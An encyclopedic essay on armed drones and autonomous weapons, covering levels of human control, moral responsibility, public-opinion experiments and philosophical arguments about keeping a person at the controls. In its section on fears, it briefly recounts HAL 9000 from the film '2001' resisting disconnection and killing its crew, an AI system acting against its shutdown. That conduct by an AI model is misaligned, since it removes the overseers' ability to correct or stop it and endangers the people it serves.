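# Fear of automation and the ideal of direct human control over remotely operated weapons

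## How remotely operated weapons work and what the dispute is about

A remotely operated weapon is one that people steer and fire from somewhere else, over a radio or satellite link. The best-known kind is the armed drone. Such weapons fall between older arms, which a soldier holds or rides in, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Many people fear autonomous weapons. They fear remotely operated ones less, or at least differently, because a person still works the controls. The dispute is about whether that direct human control matters morally.

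Some people think a weapon is clearly safer when a person guides it directly, and that someone can then answer for the killing. Critics reply that people can hand over a task without losing control of it, and that manual control doesn't guarantee that the weapon is safe or that anyone can be held responsible. Both sides are making claims about what manual control does, so this section starts with the drone itself.

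### The crew of a Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper, the standard example of a large armed drone, is a propeller aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan that the U.S. Air Force has had in service since 2007. It carries guided bombs and up to eight laser-guided Hellfire missiles, and it can stay in the air for most of a day. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a basic crew of two, a pilot who controls the aircraft and commands the mission and an enlisted sensor operator who works the cameras and guides the weapons. An earlier version, the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020), adds a mission coordinator "when required". Intelligence staff, often at other bases, watch the same video and tell the crew by voice or text chat what they think it shows.

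The two people at the controls do not usually decide on their own whether to strike. Procedures differ between operations, and many are secret, but a commander with authority over the strike generally has to approve it, sometimes through a controller who is with troops on the ground. US policy treats these as separate jobs. Directive 3000.09, which sets the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, requires people who authorise or direct the use of such weapons, and those who operate them, to take care and obey the law of war, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

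There is also a second crew, because signals sent by satellite are delayed. Reapers on distant missions have traditionally relied on satellites about 36,000 kilometres up, according to Overt Defense's *MQ-9A Performs Ground Breaking Flight Using LEO SATCOM* (2023). A radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, and relays and processing add more. Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* gives 1.2 seconds for a command to reach the drone. At its cruising speed of about 230 miles per hour, the Reaper flies some 120 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters at high altitude, but close to a runway in a crosswind it can wreck the aircraft, because the pilot is correcting for a position the drone has already left.

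So a local crew takes off and lands by direct radio, and the distant crew flies the aircraft in between. A pilot on one of these local crews told McCann, in *It takes a team to fly a Predator*, an article about the Reaper's smaller predecessor, that the time delay was "not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft". CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* says the direct radio reaches only about 170 miles from the base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a flight in September 2023 in which a crew in Africa launched a Reaper that a crew in Ohio then flew on a mission in the Middle East. Some launch crews are supplied by a private contractor, Amentum, which provides both pilots and sensor operators.

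The second crew is becoming unnecessary, mainly because landing has been automated. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that an autopilot can take off and land the aircraft by itself, though the Air Force still requires a human crew for flight safety. The Marine Corps flew its first mission of this kind with an all-Marine team in June 2024, according to Coty and Reedobrien (2024) in *VMU-3 Advancing Operations*. Satellites in lower orbits, 500 to 2,000 kilometres up, also help by shortening the delay, and the Reaper's maker began testing them in December 2022.

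### The first-person-view drone

The first-person-view drone is at the other end of the range. It is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors and an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles or watches a screen showing the view from the drone's nose, and flies it by hand into the target, so the aircraft itself is the munition. The pilot is typically a few miles away, so the delay is small. Of all common drones, this one comes closest to the picture of a person directly guiding a weapon to the point of impact.

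Drones of all kinds conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Most of these drones depend on a continuous link to an operator for flying, navigating, identifying the target and carrying out the strike. When jamming or a hill cuts the link, most fall or drift off course.

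Even hitting a target with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot for each drone involved, an operator who watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The pilot is usually carrying out someone else's decision.

### Four things a person can control

"Controlling a drone" can mean controlling at least four things: the vehicle, the camera, the choice of target or the release of the weapon. Any of these can be automated, meaning that a machine performs a task a person would otherwise perform, without the others being automated. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a study of US rules for weapons and cars, uses a similar list for weapons in general: mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger, each of which can have its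 own degree of autonomy.

| What a person may control | MQ-9 Reaper | First-person-view drone |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | An autopilot can hold height and course, take off and land; the pilot can take over by hand | The pilot steers by hand; some models assist with navigation |
| The camera | The sensor operator points it; the turret steadies the picture and can follow an object automatically | The camera usually faces forward, so the pilot aims it by steering |
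| The choice of target | People choose | People choose; on some models software picks out likely targets in the picture |
| The release of the weapon | A person fires; the missile steers itself to a laser spot | The pilot flies the drone into the target; some models can fly the last stretch themselves |

An accident in August 2025 shows how much of the Reaper's flying is already automated. A Reaper with a crew in South Dakota lost its engine at the end of a 19-hour mission. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft tried to restart the engine by itself five seconds after the failure and again some minutes later. The crew then tried to restart it manually. All the attempts failed, and the crew had to choose flat ground and bring the aircraft down there.

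The other accident began with a handover at 8,500 feet. The new crew had not noticed that the autopilot was preset to 9,000 feet, and when they unknowingly engaged it, the aircraft started to climb. The U.S. Air Force report on the accident found that the pilot mistook the climb for a malfunction and switched to manual control to stop it. This was the wrong response, because the autopilot was following its settings. The $11 million aircraft was destroyed.

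Control of the camera is also partly automated. Defense Update describes a turret that stabilises itself in six axes and tracks targets automatically, so the sensor operator can pick an object and let the turret follow it. The same turret carries the laser. When the pilot fires a Hellfire missile, the sensor operator keeps the laser spot on the target, and the missile's seeker steers toward the reflected light. People decide where the missile should go, and machinery in the turret and the missile guides it there.

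The term "remotely operated" describes where a weapon's operators are, but doesn't specify how much they do. A Reaper's operators, for example, do rather little of the flying but make nearly all of the decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human control of a weapon can be direct, supervised or delegated. Under direct control, a person determines each of the weapon's actions as it happens. Under supervised control, the machine performs the task while a person watches and can step in. Under delegated control, a person gives the machine a task and sets limits on it, as a commander does with a subordinate, and the machine carries out the task on that person's behalf.

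Military writers more often use the term "loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. Firlej and Taeihagh give the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects targets and delivers force with no human input.

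The two vocabularies only partly overlap. The loop terms concern selecting and attacking targets, so a Reaper on autopilot still has a human in the loop, even though nobody is flying it by hand. A human can also be in the loop while doing very little. In international talks on autonomous weapons, a US delegation gave the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the system recommends. The delegation argued that such an operator may control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment.

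A person on the loop can have just as little control. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine two weapons that each make the final choice of target. Nobody can override the first weapon's choice, while a person can veto the second's, but only within a very short time. They ask whether a human should count as controlling the second weapon. The answer seems to depend on whether a real person could notice a mistake and stop it in time. If nobody could, the second weapon is very close to the first.

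Here is where some familiar weapons fall:

- **A hand-flown drone** is under direct control until it hits, with a human in the loop. This is the clearest case of a person guiding a weapon.
- **A homing missile** has a human in the loop when someone picks the target and fires. After that the person has delegated the flight, and with many missiles nobody can call it back.
- **A loitering munition**, an explosive drone that circles over an area until a target appears, has no fixed place on the scale. Some models send back video and wait for an operator's approval. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, search for enemy radars and attack them without asking.
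- **An autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. A person may still be on the loop with a power of veto, or out of it altogether.

Weapons cannot be ranked on a single scale from more human control to less, because they automate different functions. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that precision-guided munitions move and trigger automatically, while people do the targeting. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun does the reverse, using motion detectors to find the target but requiring a person to fire. Which is under more human control depends on which function one cares about. For most moral purposes that is surely the choice of whom to attack, and by that measure a precision-guided munition such as a homing missile, which hardly anyone finds sinister, is under more human control than the sentry gun.

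Confusion over these terms remains a problem in policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely conflate weapons with quite different degrees of human involvement, and call any weapon that operates without constant human control autonomous. By that usage, a Hellfire missile in flight would count as an autonomous weapon.

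### Responsibility and accountability

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when they can rightly be blamed or praised for it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for this, which go back to Aristotle's view that force and ignorance can each excuse what someone does. The control condition requires that the person had the right kind of power over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what was likely to follow. Someone who could easily have checked but did not may therefore still be to blame.

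Either condition, control or knowledge, can fail while the other holds. Suppose a sensor operator keeps the laser steady on a house that analysts have reported empty, but a family is inside. The operator guided the missile accurately but did not know anyone was there. If a careful person would have trusted the report, blaming the operator seems unfair. If instead the link drops while a damaged drone is gliding toward a village, the pilot may know what is about to happen but be unable to stop it.

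Direct control bears mainly on the first condition. Working the controls gives a person power over where the weapon goes, and perhaps some knowledge too, since they see the target through a camera. How much a camera lets them know is a separate and difficult question. The control condition may not require direct control at all, since a commander who orders a strike doesn't operate the weapon, and few people would excuse the commander for that reason.

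Accountability means being required to answer for an outcome before a court, a superior or the public, and an institution can assign it by rule. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for the obligations it sets out for military AI, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). The rule determines who must answer, but whether it would be fair to blame them depends on what they could do and what they could know. An officer may lose a command over a subordinate's mistake that nobody could have foreseen. An analyst who carelessly misread a screen may deserve blame but never be questioned, because no one outside the building knows the analyst's name.

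People who want a person at the controls often want both someone who deserves the blame and someone who will have to answer for what happens. The phrase "the ideal of direct control" comes from two philosophers who doubt that direct control is what secures these. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), a chapter in a book on robots in film, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines. They also edited *Drones and Responsibility* (2016), a collection on how military drones affect the legal, political and moral responsibility of the people who design and use them. It includes chapters on drone operators, state responsibility and drones that nobody steers.

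## What people fear in automated weapons

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. At first it is the perfect colleague, good company and faster at the crew's work than they are. Then it reports a fault that the astronauts can't find, they plan to disconnect it, and it starts killing them. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio begin their 2014 chapter with HAL because the film shows both attitudes people have towards delegating work to machines. They see the same split among philosophers who write about war robots. Some expect robots to spare soldiers and civilians, while others recoil from delegating killing to a machine at all.

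In the 1970s Isaac Asimov, who wrote many stories about robots, called the fear of machines the Frankenstein complex, after the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel whose creature turns on him. Asimov thought the most obvious fear was of machinery out of control, and that as human control shrinks "the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion". He also expected people to reject the machines they feared.

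If Asimov was right about the proportion, a drone with a pilot should frighten people less than a drone without one. But "out of control" can mean several things, and so can "autonomous weapon". Bächle and Bareis (2025) point out in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that people use the term for anything from a drone to a computer virus, and that they imagine what the definitions leave out. It helps to separate the fears and ask whether a person at the controls would remove the cause of each.

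### Five fears

The simplest fear is that a weapon will malfunction and hit the wrong target. The Patriot, a highly automated American missile-defence system, has several times misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) note in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. Direct control helps if the operator has enough time and information to notice the error, but it also allows operators to make mistakes of their own, as when the Reaper crew misread their autopilot.

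People fear that an automated weapon could rebel, which would be worse than a malfunction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL fights the crew for control of the ship. Direct control is a very good protection against rebellion, because a machine that waits for a command before each action has no opportunity to rebel. But it's hard to see what rebellion would mean for a Harpy, which attacks any radar signal that matches its preset list. The fear makes more sense for a system that can form plans, as HAL does.

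An enemy might also seize the weapon or turn it against its owners. Direct control does little to prevent this and may make it more likely. A distant pilot needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam or break into. This is one reason drone makers have been moving from piloting to machine guidance. A weapon that needs no link in flight is harder to interrupt, though someone could still tamper with its software or fool its sensors.

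People also fear killings that no one answers for. Philosophers call a wrongful harm a responsibility gap if no one can fairly be held responsible for it. When a pilot is at the controls, investigators at least have someone to question, though the pilot doesn't always deserve the blame.

The last fear is that drones make war easier to start and to continue. In *Are drones out of control?*, Di Nucci (2016) argues that this is the real problem with them. The Obama administration estimated that US strikes between 2009 and 2015, including some by crewed aircraft, killed between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Other estimates put civilian deaths as high as 800. Di Nucci thinks it fairly uncontroversial that many of those killed would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones. Obama warned in 2013 that manned operations could make Americans look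 like an occupying army and set off an international crisis.

People steered the drones and fired their weapons in those strikes, so direct human control does not address this fear. If anything, remote operation causes it, because it lets a government kill without risking its own soldiers. Direct control best addresses the fear that weapons will rebel, but that fear has the least to do with the drones now in service.

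### The slippery slope

Critics can admit that a crew controls today's drones and still worry about where they lead. Di Nucci reconstructs their argument roughly as follows. Delegating some tasks to drones keeps military personnel safe and may reduce civilian deaths. Because these benefits are so obvious, people will delegate more and more tasks, until they have delegated decisions over life and death and lost control of them.

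The argument comes in two versions. One is a psychological prediction that short-term benefits will lead people into long-term trouble they never wanted. This can happen without anyone deciding that machines should choose whom to kill. A military automates landing, then the tracking of targets, then the last stretch of flight, each time for a good reason, until the crew has little left to do. Assessing this version would mean looking at how militaries have behaved and whether rules or habits have ever made them stop partway.

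The other version is normative and concerns how people ought to weigh benefits against risks. In this version, decision-makers see the danger but judge that the benefits over the next few years outweigh a distant risk of losing control. The argument is an objection to drones only if it adds that this judgment would be wrong. A critic could therefore believe the prediction and still think the benefits justify the risk, or think they don't and also doubt that anyone will drift into accepting it.

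Di Nucci suggests that one could doubt both versions, but he instead disputes a premise they share, that delegating control means having less of it. He thinks delegation normally leaves control intact and often increases it.

If Di Nucci is right, critics are wrong to think that every act of delegation reduces control a little. But someone could accept nine sensible delegations and still fear that the tenth will leave nobody able to stop the weapon. This person agrees that delegation is different from loss of control, but predicts that it will eventually lead to it. Di Nucci's point is about the concept of control, so it can't settle whether that prediction is true.

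### Is there a bias towards direct control?

Di Nucci blames a bias towards conscious and direct control for the fact that so many people hold the premise he rejects. Drones have nobody on board, so people see them as a step towards losing control over violence, even when a crew is flying them from the ground.

He cites no experiments on this bias in the article, but psychologists have run some relevant ones. If the bias exists, people should overrate the control they get from doing something themselves, or underrate the control they keep when a machine does it for them.

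The best-known evidence that people overrate their control comes from lotteries. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold $1 tickets to 53 office workers. Half chose their ticket and half were given one. Shortly before the draw, she asked how much they would sell their ticket for. According to *Why Are People Reluctant to Exchange Lottery Tickets?* (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 1996), the choosers wanted more than $8 on average and the others $2. Ten choosers and five non-choosers at first refused to sell. Langer called this an illusion of control because the choosers behaved as if their choice had improved the odds.

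But people can ask a high price for a lottery ticket without expecting to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave tickets to 61 engineering students and offered an expensive truffle to anyone who would swap theirs for another. Thirty-six refused, but only five of them thought their own ticket was more likely to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter concluded that the students were afraid of regretting the swap.

Most attempts to replicate Langer's result have failed. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) reports that Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments in 1995 and none reproduced it. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) describes 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, participants either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. Those who picked averaged 5.49 and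 the others 5.45. Where choice did seem to make a difference, it was because some people already believed that one option was luckier and chose it when they could.

Langer also studied involvement, which is closer to flying a drone than choosing a ticket is. Clark and Wohl (2021) describe an experiment in which some people's involvement with their lottery ticket was spread over several days, while others did everything on the day of purchase. On the day of the draw, both groups could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. In the more involved group, 64 percent kept their ticket, compared with 32 percent in the other group. The more involved group was also more confident of winning. The experiments on choice don't overturn this result. But a lottery ticket gives its owner no control, while a drone pilot has a good deal, so even a well-established illusion of control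 in lotteries would not show that pilots, or people who read about pilots, are wrong about how much control steering gives.

Research on autopilots is more relevant. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, put 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at flying, in front of a flight simulator. Another aircraft would appear in their path and they had to change heading to avoid it. The simulator always detected the conflict automatically, and the amount of further automation varied:

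- The participant chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out.
- The machine chose the heading, and the participant set it and pressed the button.
- The machine chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The machine did everything while the participant watched.

Each person did nine trials at each level. Berberian and colleagues measured the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing what happens, in two ways. After each block, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. After every trial, they estimated the delay between the command and the message showing whether the conflict was resolved. People tend to perceive the gap between their own deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is, so psychologists treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

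With every step of automation, the ratings fell and the estimated delays grew. The two measures were strongly correlated within each person, at −0.84 on average. The effects were large, although their exact size is uncertain with only 13 participants. When the real delay was only 750 milliseconds, automation did not significantly change the estimates.

Three of the levels ended in the same button press, but people felt less responsible for the manoeuvre when the machine had picked the heading, and less still when it had also set the heading. An operator who merely approves a system's recommendations may therefore feel little agency, even when they pull the trigger themselves.

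The experiment shows that people feel less in control when they do less of the controlling, but this does not establish a bias. The participants really were doing less, and they rated their control accordingly. Berberian and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the aircraft was now more likely to crash, or whether they believed they could still intervene. Di Nucci's argument depends on people mistaking a weaker feeling of agency for a weaker ability to get what they want, which the experiment did not test.

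Feeling out of control behind an autopilot may be useful. If a proposal discussed in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* is right, the feeling reflects a real risk, because operators who lose their sense of agency are worse at taking over when automation fails. The paper gives the staff of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, as examples of operators who may have been unable to retake control.

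### What the public says

Surveys show what makes opposition to autonomous weapons rise and fall, though they can't measure whether people misunderstand control. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans and found 55 percent opposed, nearly 40 percent of them "strongly", as she reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?* Polls by the research company Ipsos found similar majorities elsewhere. In its December 2020 poll of 28 countries, commissioned by a campaign for a ban, 62 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021).

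Some of the reasons people give don't match the five fears. Amnesty International (2019) reported that among opponents in an earlier Ipsos poll, 54 percent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, but 66 percent said that machines should not be allowed to kill. The second reason is a moral objection that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

In 2018, Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether the fear comes from films like Kubrick's, and described the results in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Reminding people of science fiction made no significant difference overall to their views, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". People who had watched a lot of science fiction were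 more opposed, especially after the reminder.

So the label and the reminder don't explain why most Americans are opposed. We can learn less from the experiment about the slow influence of fiction, because nearly everyone has grown up with stories about murderous machines and there is no unexposed group for comparison.

Military usefulness matters more. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) told some respondents that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. These respondents supported the weapons more than those who got no such context. He used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), but its baseline opposition was similar to that in Carpenter's sample.

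Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that researchers should ask for people's views without priming them. The dispute matters legally because the Martens Clause, a treaty provision, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and supporters of a ban cite polls as evidence of what that conscience forbids. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he was testing how context changes opinion, and that most people know too little about the subject to have fixed views. He had not included a condition in which autonomous weapons performed worse than other weapons, and he expected that one would have increased opposition. His results therefore show that opinion can change, but they are weaker evidence of how a real public debate would change it.

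Rosendorf and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the dispute about direct control. They gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The story had five versions, which varied the risk that each drone would misidentify its target and whether the text named someone responsible for any civilian deaths. Respondents then said which drone they preferred.

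Americans initially had a substantial aversion to the autonomous drone, but their preferences shifted quickly towards it when the scenario gave it even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying the target. Telling them that military commanders would be responsible had no detectable effect. There was only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed.

These results count against the idea that a stubborn bias towards direct control explains the fear. People with such a bias should still prefer the human pilot when told that the pilot is a little less accurate, and many of these respondents did not. They seem to have assumed that the machine would make more mistakes. The results also fit poorly with the answers people give pollsters, since neither accountability nor dignity affected opinion as much as error did. However, the respondents read a story that gave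 them the error rates, and no one has such clear figures in a war.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Mind over Metal* (2026), a later experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive.

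The largest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), compares autonomous killing with other military uses of AI. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six uses, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous defence system came last in every country. Even so, its lowest national average, in the United Kingdom, was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint.

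People who thought AI was good for society were much more willing to accept the autonomous system, and people who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were less willing. But people who saw more risk in AI were also somewhat more supportive, the opposite of what Asimov would have predicted. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may want their own military to have a dangerous technology because they expect other countries to get it, though their data can't confirm this.

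### Bad causes and real objects

If Di Nucci is right after all that people fear automated weapons because they overvalue direct control, would that show there is nothing to fear?

A bias could explain why people worry about automated weapons, but it would not show how often such weapons hit the wrong people. Someone may be afraid of dogs because of a film they saw as a child, and the dog in front of them may still bite. Whatever first made people nervous about the Patriot missile system, it did misidentify friendly aircraft.

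If many people fear automated weapons because they share one bias, a poll showing 62 percent opposition is weak evidence that the weapons are unsafe. Showing that they are unsafe requires accident records, tests and an account of who could have intervened.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept that the fear has some basis, because delegating to machines can carry unacceptable risks, particularly in war. But focusing on risk leaves out the people who told Ipsos that machines should not be allowed to kill. They may not be predicting an accident, in which case a better safety record would not resolve their objection.

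## Moral arguments for keeping a person at the controls

People can object to letting machines kill for reasons other than the risk of accidents. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to work out what could be wrong with a weapon that chooses its own targets, even if it chooses well. Some argue that killing requires judgment, which machines lack. Others argue that a human being owes it to anyone who is killed to make that decision, or that a person, unlike a machine, can always refuse to fire.

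These arguments come from the debate about autonomous weapons, and none of them mentions steering. They might support direct control, or they might support something weaker, such as a human decision made some time before the attack. An example helps to tell which. A fighter with a rifle is crossing a yard. He is a lawful target, nobody else is near, and he dies in each of three versions of the story:

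- **The hand-flown drone.** A pilot watches him through the drone's camera and steers it into him.
- **The homing missile.** An operator picks him out on a screen and launches a missile that follows him by itself. Nobody can call it back.
- **The autonomous weapon.** A commander sends a weapon to search a few square kilometres for armed fighters. An hour later it finds him and attacks.

The weapons are equally accurate and do the same harm, so any moral difference must lie in what people decided, when they decided it and whether they had this man in mind.

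### Judgment

"Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes," wrote the philosopher Peter Asaro in 2012, in a line that Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, quotes as a summary of this position. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before killing someone in war, the attacker has to weigh the reasons for and against killing that person in that situation.
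2. No list of rules written in advance can settle every such case, so the weighing takes judgment.
3. Machines don't have judgment.
4. Therefore people must not leave the decision to kill to a machine.

The first two steps are plausible given the rules of war. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian can lawfully be targeted only while doing something that is likely to cause enough military harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A man carrying a rifle might be a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats. An attacker also has to compare the expected harm to civilians with the military gain, though the two have no common unit.

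Most of the dispute is about the third step. The philosopher Bradley Strawser and two co-authors defended it in 2015, arguing that AI systems are built from lists of rules and that no such list captures good moral behaviour. Erich Riesen responds in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022). He doubts that AI systems are lists of rules, and his view is the stronger one, since most current systems learn from examples rather than written rules. But his main reply is that a weapon needs no judgment of its own. People can decide beforehand what counts as surrender and how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and the weapon then applies their decisions. Engineers have to test whether it does so reliably, because philosophical argument can't settle that.

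Strawser and his co-authors have a second argument, which would hold even if the machine never made a mistake. A racist might join the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but only ever shoot people he may lawfully shoot. Most of us would still not want him there, because he kills for the wrong reasons. An autonomous weapon is open to a similar objection, because it kills for no reasons at all. They consider this objection serious but think a large enough benefit could outweigh it, so it doesn't justify a total ban.

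An autonomous weapon has no reasons for killing, but neither does a rifle. The reasons belong to the person who fires it. The same is true of a remotely operated missile when its operator has reasons for killing a particular man. It is less clearly true of an autonomous weapon, because its commander had reasons for killing armed fighters in general and had never seen the man it killed.

The argument from judgment separates the autonomous weapon from the missile and the hand-flown drone, but it doesn't separate those two from each other. The missile's operator looked at the man and weighed the case before firing. The argument requires a judgment about the particular target, made close enough to the attack that the facts are unlikely to change. Flying the drone by hand lets the pilot update that judgment until the end, which has some value if a child might run into the yard, although a pilot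 who has two seconds and a blurred picture is hardly judging anything.

Even an autonomous weapon can sometimes meet the requirement for human judgment. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, points to the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships by shooting down incoming missiles on its own. The commander switches it to automatic fire only when it is nearly certain that anything small and fast in the sky is hostile. Müller argues that a commander could similarly release an autonomous aircraft over a stretch of ocean that only the enemy's navy occupies. The commander's judgment about the area then covers everything the weapon could find there, which would not be true in a village where farmers also own rifles.

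Even if machines could one day tell fighters from civilians better than people can, Asaro would have them advise soldiers and leave the decision to the soldiers. The machines' greater accuracy helps only if the soldiers know when to trust them and have time to think. Otherwise, the soldiers will either approve every recommendation or overrule the machines when they are right.

### Respect

The argument from respect is about what an attacker owes the target. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who was then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that decisions over life and death in war "may require compassion and intuition". The underlying idea is that an enemy soldier is still a person. Someone may have the right to kill him, but only while recognising that they are ending a human life. A machine can't recognise this, so if it decides that he dies, it treats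 him as an object, and he is wronged even though he was a lawful target.

The idea has roots in the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in the 1970s that whatever we do to someone on purpose, even in war, we must do to him as a person. On this view, a soldier can shoot at an enemy without denying the enemy's humanity, because the hostility is directed at him and at the threat he poses.

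Critics reply that this idealizes war. Horowitz points out that armies have killed impersonally and on an industrial scale since at least the nineteenth century, citing the first day of the Battle of the Somme, when the British suffered nearly 60,000 casualties. He also asks why a quick death from a machine's bullet should be less dignified than being beaten to death by a person.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, compares the autonomous weapon with a mortar. A soldier who fires a shell toward enemy positions doesn't choose which of the people there will die. Similarly, when a programmer tells a weapon to attack enemy combatants and it selects one of three, the victim dies because he happened to be there. If the mortar doesn't violate a combatant's dignity, it's hard to see why the autonomous weapon's selection would.

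One could answer that the mortar's operator at least knows what it is to have a life and to risk it. Leveringhaus doubts that this condition holds in modern war. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO's bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates, released their bombs and went home without seeing anyone. If attackers owe it to the people they kill to have the value of those people's lives in mind, these pilots probably did not.

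The argument from respect gives a less clear result in the yard case than the argument from judgment does. The drone pilot watched the man, and the missile's operator selected him. The commander of the autonomous weapon did neither, but a mortar crew doesn't either. Anyone who condemns the autonomous weapon on this ground should also condemn unobserved artillery and, even more clearly, landmines, which kill whoever steps on them. Some people will readily accept that, and landmines do trouble people partly for this reason. But then they are objecting to killing people whom nobody has picked out, and automation is only one way of doing that.

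Supporters can also reply that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because people everywhere understand it as contempt. If people understand sending a machine to kill someone in the same way, then sending one expresses contempt, whatever the commander feels.

I think most readers will agree that this is the best version of the argument, but it makes the wrongness of killing by machine depend on what people happen to feel. In the survey experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, a slightly lower risk of error was enough to weaken Americans' aversion to the autonomous drone. People don't usually relax their objection to mutilating corpses when told of a practical benefit, so the convention against killing by machine, if there is one, seems much weaker.

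These arguments don't support direct control in particular. A person can recognise a human life when selecting a target and then let a missile guide itself there, while a pilot with a joystick may see only a shape on a screen.

### Refusal

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench half-dressed and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held back "because of that detail about the trousers". He wrote that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

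The political theorist Michael Walzer made the story famous among scholars of the ethics of war, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base a case against autonomous weapons on it in *Programmed to Obey*. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants but do not oblige them to, so a soldier can hold his fire out of pity or on an impulse he couldn't explain. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds leaves no room for this restraint. They therefore object to such a weapon even assuming it obeys the law better than people do.

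Leveringhaus had earlier made a similar argument, which he calls the Argument from Human Agency. As he restates it in 2022, soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders, and this ability to refuse distinguishes a human agent from an artificial one. Once an unsupervised autonomous weapon is on its way, no one can revise the decision to kill.

Leveringhaus's argument avoids some of the problems with the argument from respect because it doesn't require showing that the person killed was wronged. He accepts that an enemy combatant has no right to be spared, but mercy is valuable partly because nobody is entitled to it. He argues that killing can be permissible and still undesirable, particularly in war, where people are liable to attack simply because they belong to an army.

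A programmer might try to build mercy into a weapon. It could spare anyone who is half-dressed, or let one lawful target in ten go at random, which would probably save more lives than Orwell did by holding his fire. Shany and Shereshevsky would not be satisfied, because they value a choice that nobody settled in advance, so their argument has little to do with how many people survive.

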